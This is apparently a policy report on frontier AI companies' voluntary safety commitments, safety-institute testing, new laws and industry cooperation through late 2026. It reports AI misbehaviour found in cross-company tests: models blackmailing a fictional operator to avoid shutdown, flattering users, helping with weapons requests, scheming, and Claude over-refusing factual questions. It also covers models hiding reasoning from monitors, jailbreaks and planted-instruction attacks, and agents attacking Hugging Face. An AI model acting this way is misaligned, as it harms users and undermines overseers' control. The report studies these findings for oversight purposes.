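Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to make promises to Joe Biden's White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* begins with security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, and support research on social risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September.

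Fortune (2023) immediately pointed out that the companies had promised outside oversight without settling who would audit them or hold them to account. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a newsletter from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. The companies intended to keep the promises only until regulation covered the same issues.

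The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a model as strong as GPT-4 without the promises applying to it (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The September version closed this gap for the companies that signed later by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

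Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments attending, including the United States and China, declared that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together, but their declaration placed no duty on any company. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that companies and a smaller group of governments, without China, would work together to test new models before release. Critics called the summit "worthy but toothless" (Fortune, 2024). Some participants wrote an open letter asking for enforceable rules instead of "self-regulatory or voluntary measures".

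The companies that signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 made more definite promises. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to define the threshold at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below it. "In the extreme", a company that could not keep risks below it would not develop or deploy the model.

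A company might have to give up a whole generation of models to keep that last promise, which made it the most demanding promise in the table. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. It could also change its approach later, as long as it publicly explained why.

At the end of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for AI models, including models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

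### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check of the White House commitments in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and leaks and news reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases by discussion.

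The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3 percent.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues think the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories built few models of their own, so promises about protecting weights made little sense for them. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act.

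Companies scored lower on securing model weights than on any other commitment, on either of the two averages that Wang and colleagues report. The average is 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results because they give Palantir no points in one place and all three in another. At least ten of the 16 companies published no evidence of protecting their weights in the ways they had promised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.

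A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well but not say how, because describing the defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so the study measures disclosure as much as conduct.

Other features of the scoring inflated the companies' results. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no such models. Without the four indicators on labelling, the overall average would fall to about 47 percent. Every company also earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which serves as advertising even for a company that hasn't promised to do it.

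The companies competing most closely at the frontier scored best, which counts against the simplest version of the 2023 forecast. They were also mostly large or well-funded companies that faced more questions about safety, and they may have done many of these things without a promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. OpenAI failed the criterion for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, in the same year that Jan Leike resigned over much the same complaint.

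Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions a year earlier. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on testing and labelling, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Neither study covers the changes in 2025.

### Early access for the British institute

A dispute over Britain's AI Safety Institute showed how much the wording of a promise mattered. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the institute that access.

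Google DeepMind was the exception, though it gave only limited access. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without such a test. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies going through separate tests in every country.

It is less certain that the companies had broken a promise. In June 2023 Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and priority access does not necessarily mean access before release. The Bletchley pledge was even looser. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) calls it the "Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", which means it was the chair's summary of a meeting.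 It was not a contract specifying which models the institute would get, how long before launch, or with what level of access. A company's lawyers could read it as a general intention to cooperate, even if Sunak presented it as a landmark agreement.

Commercial pressure may have made companies slower to hand over their models, since an outside test takes staff time in the busiest weeks before a launch. But the institute was only a few months old, and neither Clark nor Clegg mentioned rivals. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

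### The Seoul deadline

The commitments had 20 signatories by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The British government had added the newcomers to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), by 7 February.

Nine of the original 16 companies met the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and the South Korean company Naver. On the first day of the summit, xAI published a draft that covered only future models. The company promised a finished version within three months but took six.

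The other six missed the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, France's Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu. METR's December 2025 list of frameworks still had none from these six or from two of the companies that joined late, China's 01.AI and MiniMax.

Competition is a poor explanation for most of these failures. Writing a framework does not delay a product, and nearly all the companies under the heaviest pressure wrote one. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral and Zhipu competed with the leaders, but they may have expected no penalty for ignoring a promise that nobody enforced.

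Companies that met the deadline had more trouble keeping their other commitments. They had promised to explain publicly any change in their approach, but Google and xAI loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without saying why. Publishing a paragraph of reasons takes little effort, so this breach looks more like indifference than a response to competitive pressure. Anthropic did give its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. But its policy now lets it proceed because of its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

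In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a system card. Google answered that it was fulfilling them. The politicians had a strong case that Google had broken the spirit of the commitments, because the transparency promises were meant to let outsiders check a company's work. But Google could argue that it had kept to the text, which set no date for publishing test results. Companies had also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, and a company could satisfy that clause by admitting that no outsider had been involved.

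### What the safety institutes did

Britain's institute grew out of a task force that Sunak had set up in June 2023 with £100 million. In May 2024 it published its first results, reporting that basic jailbreaks worked on all five of the unnamed large language models it had tested. The same month it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it hoped to test, and governments at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

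The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were much clearer than the promise made at Bletchley, and the companies acted on them within weeks.

The two institutes ran their first joint test on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch on 22 October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the American testers also tried to get past its safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks usually got the model to give answers it should have refused.

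The institutes next jointly tested OpenAI's o1, which was released in full on 5 December. It solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models they tried had solved. The best of those models solved 35 percent. The institutes' report on Sonnet came out 28 days after the model's launch, and their report on o1 after 13 days, so customers had both models before the public could read the results.

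Neither institute could block a release, demand more time or force a company to hand over a model. Anthropic launched Sonnet even though known methods could defeat its safeguards. That was defensible, since other companies' models had the same weakness and Anthropic did not think Sonnet could give much help with weapons. But the decision was Anthropic's alone, and would have been even if the testers had found something worse. The institutes also cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

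In February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. The change was modest in practice, because the institute's best-known work had been on severe dangers from the start.

The American institute changed more. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He kept its voluntary tests but told it to assess foreign AI systems and help protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad. That September, CAISI reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted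 in their tasks. The finding was useful both to people considering DeepSeek and to a government that wanted the world to buy American models.

The tests continued after both changes. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

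OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promise of access through a change of president and a year of faster launches. The 2023 forecast implied that they would break it if giving access were burdensome, but it probably wasn't. The companies received free help from government experts, some of whom had security clearances and knew things about weapons that company staff did not, and the companies could still launch on the day they had planned. It is not known what they would have done if an institute had asked for another three months.

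### Promises that became law

The European Union and California turned some of these promises into legal duties in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this group. The duties began on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them.

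A company that follows the safety chapter of the Code writes a safety framework, tests its models for specified dangers and usually brings in independent evaluators. The dangers include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and notifies the office of serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

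Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, as did Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which neither safety institute could do. But the law delayed these powers until August 2026, after the period this report covers.

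California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

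SB 53 requires a company that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google and xAI had made the same promise in Seoul but did not keep it. The law still allows a company to weaken its framework, so Anthropic was free to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 as long as it explained the decision.

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in that much in less than an hour. The European maximum for a company with €10 billion in sales is €300 million. California's fine alone is unlikely to outweigh what a company gains by hurrying, though the company might also fear the publicity and fines for repeated violations.

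Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it over the summer, within about three months of promising in Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous. The bill went further than that promise in several respects, and the companies said they preferred federal rules, so their opposition doesn't prove that they made the promise in bad faith. But no federal law followed, and in 2026 the Trump administration proposed to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

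### The White House Accord of 2026

Trump had revoked Biden's rule that developers share their test results with the government, but he returned to the idea in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had dangerous hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary system that would give the government early access to the most powerful models. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review, but PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that he put off signing that version after industry complained, then cut the period to 30 days.

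Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this order and a national security memorandum four days later as a turn away from the free hand Trump had first given the industry. In June the government also applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, this forced the company to remove them from public access. No safety institute had been able to force such a removal. The case suggests that a government can stop a release without an AI safety law by stretching a law written for another purpose.

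Officials finished the voluntary system's rules in August but kept them secret, so outsiders could not judge the system. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules. Without them, the public could not check whether companies did what they had agreed to do, the same problem Wang and colleagues had found with the 2023 commitments.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

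*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, watches for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes sure its models do not hack into systems. Second, a separate internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor checks them as well. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

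The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised mainly to test their models before release. It covers models during training as well as in use, and it makes particular people inside the company responsible for checking whether the safeguards work. Its provisions for reporting are narrower. The auditors report to the company's own board, whereas in 2023 the companies promised to share information about risks with governments and to publish reports on their models.

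Trump's voluntary AI safety accord carries no penalties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) contrasts this with his description of the accord as "morally binding". Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies could decide how much oversight to accept. A company could claim to have met the accord's third requirement by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it a narrow task.

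The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Like the 2023 commitments, the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its controls into law later.

The accord also places no limit on the speed of development. Two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them at once, with a way to verify compliance. A company could keep every promise in the accord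 and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed, and one that chose to wait had no assurance that the other five would do the same.

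## Cooperation and restraint among rival companies

No frontier company paused when the Future of Life Institute asked all of them to in 2023. But over the next three years, rivals worked together on safety in several ways, and some companies held products back on their own. Whether this counts as evidence against a race depends on how much speed, revenue or position they gave up.

The prisoner's dilemma in the first section shows why it matters whether cooperating requires a company to give something up. In that game, company A does better by hurrying whether company B tests fully (4 against 3) or hurries (2 against 0). Suppose the two also warn each other about tricks that defeat their safeguards, and that these warnings are worth 1 to each company whatever else it does. Every payoff then rises by 1, and A still does better by hurrying (5 against 4, or 3 against 1). The companies can therefore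 share warnings in good faith and race as hard as before. But a company in this game would do worse by giving up sales or a lead while its rivals carry on, so one that does this either faces different payoffs or wants something besides winning.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments (Anthropic, 2023). They wanted it to support safety research, develop technical tests and build a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In Fortune, Confino (2023) quoted an early warning that policymakers might end up with lax rules "virtually co-written by the industry players who stand to gain".

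In October 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists put together more than $10 million for independent safety research. Microsoft was reportedly investing about $10 billion in OpenAI that year, roughly a thousand times as much. The Forum also published guidance for its members and others, including briefs in early 2025 on thresholds in safety frameworks and on how to report biological safety tests.

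The Frontier Model Forum's most useful product is probably the agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they may share: flaws such as jailbreaks, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

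Companies lose little by sharing a jailbreak with rivals. The same trick often works on several models, and a disaster involving one company's chatbot would lead regulators to crack down on all of them. A company gives up more by telling a rival that its unreleased model has a dangerous ability, because this reveals how far its research has progressed. The agreement covers such abilities, but sharing is voluntary and confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often companies have disclosed one.

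In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gave no figures and did not mention any release that a company had changed or delayed as a result. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, which did not include xAI or the Chinese developers.

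### A joint paper and tests of each other's models

In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A person or a second AI system can read the steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers, and sometimes catch the model planning to cheat or deceive. The researchers warned that this monitoring could stop working. If developers train a model to make its reasoning look good, it may learn to hide its intentions, and future models may reason in numbers that nobody can read. The researchers asked developers to measure how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

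Signing the paper required almost nothing of the companies, but following its last recommendation might mean rejecting a faster or cheaper design because its reasoning was unreadable. By September 2026, Mills reported that the leading models were revealing less about how they reached their answers. The researchers had hoped for the opposite, but this doesn't prove that any company broke a promise, because they had made only recommendations.

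In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models. They published the results on 27 August.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Tests | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, undermining oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
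| Better results | o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall | Claude was strong at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

Anthropic's most serious finding was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in simulated conversations, gave detailed help to users who claimed to be making drugs or biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks. The models from both companies, except o3, flattered users too much, in some cases encouraging people who seemed delusional. All the models at least sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to shut them down.

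OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of factual questions in one test, so they made few false statements but were often no help. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. OpenAI also tested for scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates.

Publishing a rival's criticism takes some courage, and most ChatGPT users had been talking to GPT-4o until that month. The exercise probably hurt OpenAI's reputation a little. But it didn't delay anything, because both companies tested only models that were already public, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out. The companies would have sacrificed much more speed and secrecy if each had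 let the other test a finished model before launch and had waited for the result.

The two companies were also competing. On 1 August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, a kind of cooperation that is compatible with a race.

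### Products that companies held back

A single company's decision to wait may be better evidence of restraint, because a rival can use the time to catch up or move ahead. The table lists four cases in which a company cited safety as a reason for withholding or delaying a release.

| Product | Announced | Released | Competing products in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Voicebox, which generates speech | June 2023 | Not released | ElevenLabs |
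| OpenAI's Sora, which generates video | February 2024 | December 2024 | Kling, Runway Gen-3 |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which copies voices | March 2024 | Only to selected customers through 2025 | ElevenLabs |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | March 2025 | August 2025 | Kimi K2, Qwen3 |

Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and tried it with a few partners, but held off on a wide release because of the danger of fraud and deception, especially in an election year. It also had legal reasons to be careful, because a product that let anyone copy any voice could have led to many disputes. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's ready-made voices after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like hers.

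OpenAI did give up some revenue by holding back voice cloning. ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells it, was growing fast and had sales of about $200 million a year by September 2025. But OpenAI expected about $13 billion in revenue that year, so taking all of ElevenLabs' business would have added only about 1.5 percent. Voice cloning also did nothing for OpenAI's position at the frontier. OpenAI showed real restraint, but it gave up little revenue and did not keep voice cloning off the market.

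Sora's ten-month delay looks more damaging, since Chinese and American rivals released video generators while OpenAI's was still in testing. But preventing impersonation and other harms was only one of three reasons that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, gave for the wait in October 2024. He also said that the model needed improving and that OpenAI did not have enough computing power. The version released in December was much faster than the one shown in February. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much sooner it would have launched Sora if safety had been the only thing left to fix.

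The open-weight model is a clearer case. OpenAI first postponed it in June 2025, when Altman said the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. On 11 July, he postponed the following week's planned release to allow more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user could achieve. The copies did not reach OpenAI's High threshold, and the company released the model on 5 August.

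Some observers suspected that OpenAI had another motive for the second delay. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, that same day, and OpenAI may have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison. Still, OpenAI did run the tests, which concerned a danger specific to open weights. The second delay lasted about three weeks, and OpenAI lost no direct sales because it was giving the model away. Meta gave up even less by withholding Voicebox, a research project whose method it published.

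In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had held back a nearly finished tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text for about a year. The tool would have let teachers and others detect that text. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 percent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival's chatbot did not. OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing the tool, including that the watermark was easy to remove and could harm people who write in a second language. Those reasons have some merit, but Google, which had fewer users to lose, had begun watermarking Gemini's text that May.

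### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes the most valuable kind of cooperation risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without weighing their benefits. A promise between two companies to delay their models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

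Felstead shows that much depends on the form of the promise. He examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed in 2023. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and alerts the other developers, who stop work on similar models too. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
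|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | High, because a court could treat it as illegal *per se* |
| Each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies' defence |
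| A law requires the pause | None |

Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and to help it instead, could cause legal trouble. OpenAI is free to stop competing on its own, but helping the rival would probably require an agreement, and Felstead thinks a court might treat that agreement as a restriction of output.

Even if the federal government declined to prosecute, state attorneys general and private companies could still sue under the Sherman Act, so a customer who had to wait for a better model might bring a case. In 2024, American regulators also withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidance and legal protection modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. The law also makes companies wary of smaller steps, such as sharing safety information. In May 2026, the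 Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer protections to encourage such sharing.

These obstacles explain why companies did not sign an agreement to slow down, but they are a weaker excuse for not slowing down than companies sometimes imply. Any company could have paused alone, and the companies could have jointly asked governments to make everyone pause, since American law generally protects competitors who lobby together. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the binding rules that California considered in 2024.

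### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei did not support a pause in 2023, or a unilateral promise to pause when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. He changed his position on 12 September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow how fast they improved their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of models might do once it was more capable. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

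Amodei thought the time gained by a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available that year. This is a better argument against stopping research than against longer tests, which were already finding problems in 2023. His three steps were outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support.

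Other company heads joined the call within two days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This would extend the 2025 exercise to unreleased models, and it could slow a company down and expose its secrets. But Musk also signed the 2023 pause letter and started xAI a few months later, so his support for restraint is weak evidence of what his company would do.

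Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The next month, OpenAI shelved a launch after a model failed its safety tests. But a general promise to slow down is hard to check without a stated pace to measure it against. The White House also gave the companies little encouragement to slow down. Mills quotes Trump's reply to the slowdown debate, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and reports that more than $7 trillion of planned spending over five years depended on continued progress.

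In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a common standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei's essay appeared, and OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

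The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Li Jia (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises reports that a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected to more regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. By late September they were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. It would set rules for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and it might run its own tests.

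The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than it is. American brokers have to belong to FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency and can fine them or ban them from the industry. The companies had not said what powers their body would have. The planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, though these are among the competitors a careful company would worry about most. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless someone also requires the companies to fix the problems the testers find.

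A standards body could still help with the antitrust problem, because courts apply the rule of reason to standards work by qualifying organisations. An agreement on how to test a model might then carry less legal risk than an agreement to delay one. The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had not announced a launch by early December.

Anthropic had gone further on its own. Outside evaluators had begun work inside the company, and it had joined five others in signing the White House Accord. It had also put off pretraining its next model, and on 30 November it announced a limit on using AI to improve AI. For 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that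 the wait could lengthen over time.

The 14-day wait is a small limit. Anthropic launched a leading model about every 80 days in 2025, so by a rough calculation, adding 14 days to each cycle would reduce the number of models it produces a year by about 15 percent. The true effect would be smaller, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei wanted a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumptions would cut the number of models by about 43 to 53 percent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14 days.

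The delay to pretraining is the more serious sacrifice. It will last at least six weeks, and no rival has to delay its own training. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term effects, but it suggests that a successful company could slow down without immediately losing investors' confidence. Anthropic could also spare six weeks more easily than a company trying to catch up, because METR estimated that it was improving its models unusually quickly.

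In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages both safety practices and racing at other companies. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But Anthropic attracts such people partly by being at the frontier, and its progress gives rivals a reason to speed up. They can copy its use of evaluators without falling behind, whereas copying its training delay would let someone else get ahead.

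## Whether competition caused the changes

The changes of 2023 to 2025 confirm the predictions only if companies would have moved more slowly or kept stricter rules without their rivals. Nobody can observe what they would have done, but the details of particular decisions and the differences between companies under different pressures offer some evidence.

### Other explanations for the same changes

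| Possible cause | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of which tests matter | Anthropic's decision to test less often while it improved its methods | OpenAI's single week of tests for GPT-4o |
| Smaller updates | OpenAI's reuse of existing safeguards for GPT-5.2 | The short tests of o3, a large improvement |
| Change of US administration | Google's removal of its weapons pledge in February 2025 | Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024 |
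| Investors' demands | OpenAI's push to keep ChatGPT growing | Safety rules that make exceptions for a rival's behaviour |
| Direct government pressure | The military terms that OpenAI accepted in 2026 | Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025 |

Some of the changes predate the new administration. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military work a year before Donald Trump took office and shortened the GPT-4o tests eight months before. His return may have made later changes easier, since OpenAI, Google and xAI all loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025. But a government that stops asking for safety work only makes it easier for a company to do less of it, so something else must explain why the company wanted to.

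Direct pressure from officials explains even less of the change outside military work. None of the accounts of OpenAI's shortened tests mentions an official who asked for them, and in 2024 the White House was asking for more testing.

If companies had dropped tests only because they learned which ones were useful, they would likely have replaced them with better ones and explained why. Anthropic did some of this, but Google and xAI gave no reasons for their changes. Testers also learned things that required more work, such as how readily a model cheats on a task or notices that someone is testing it.

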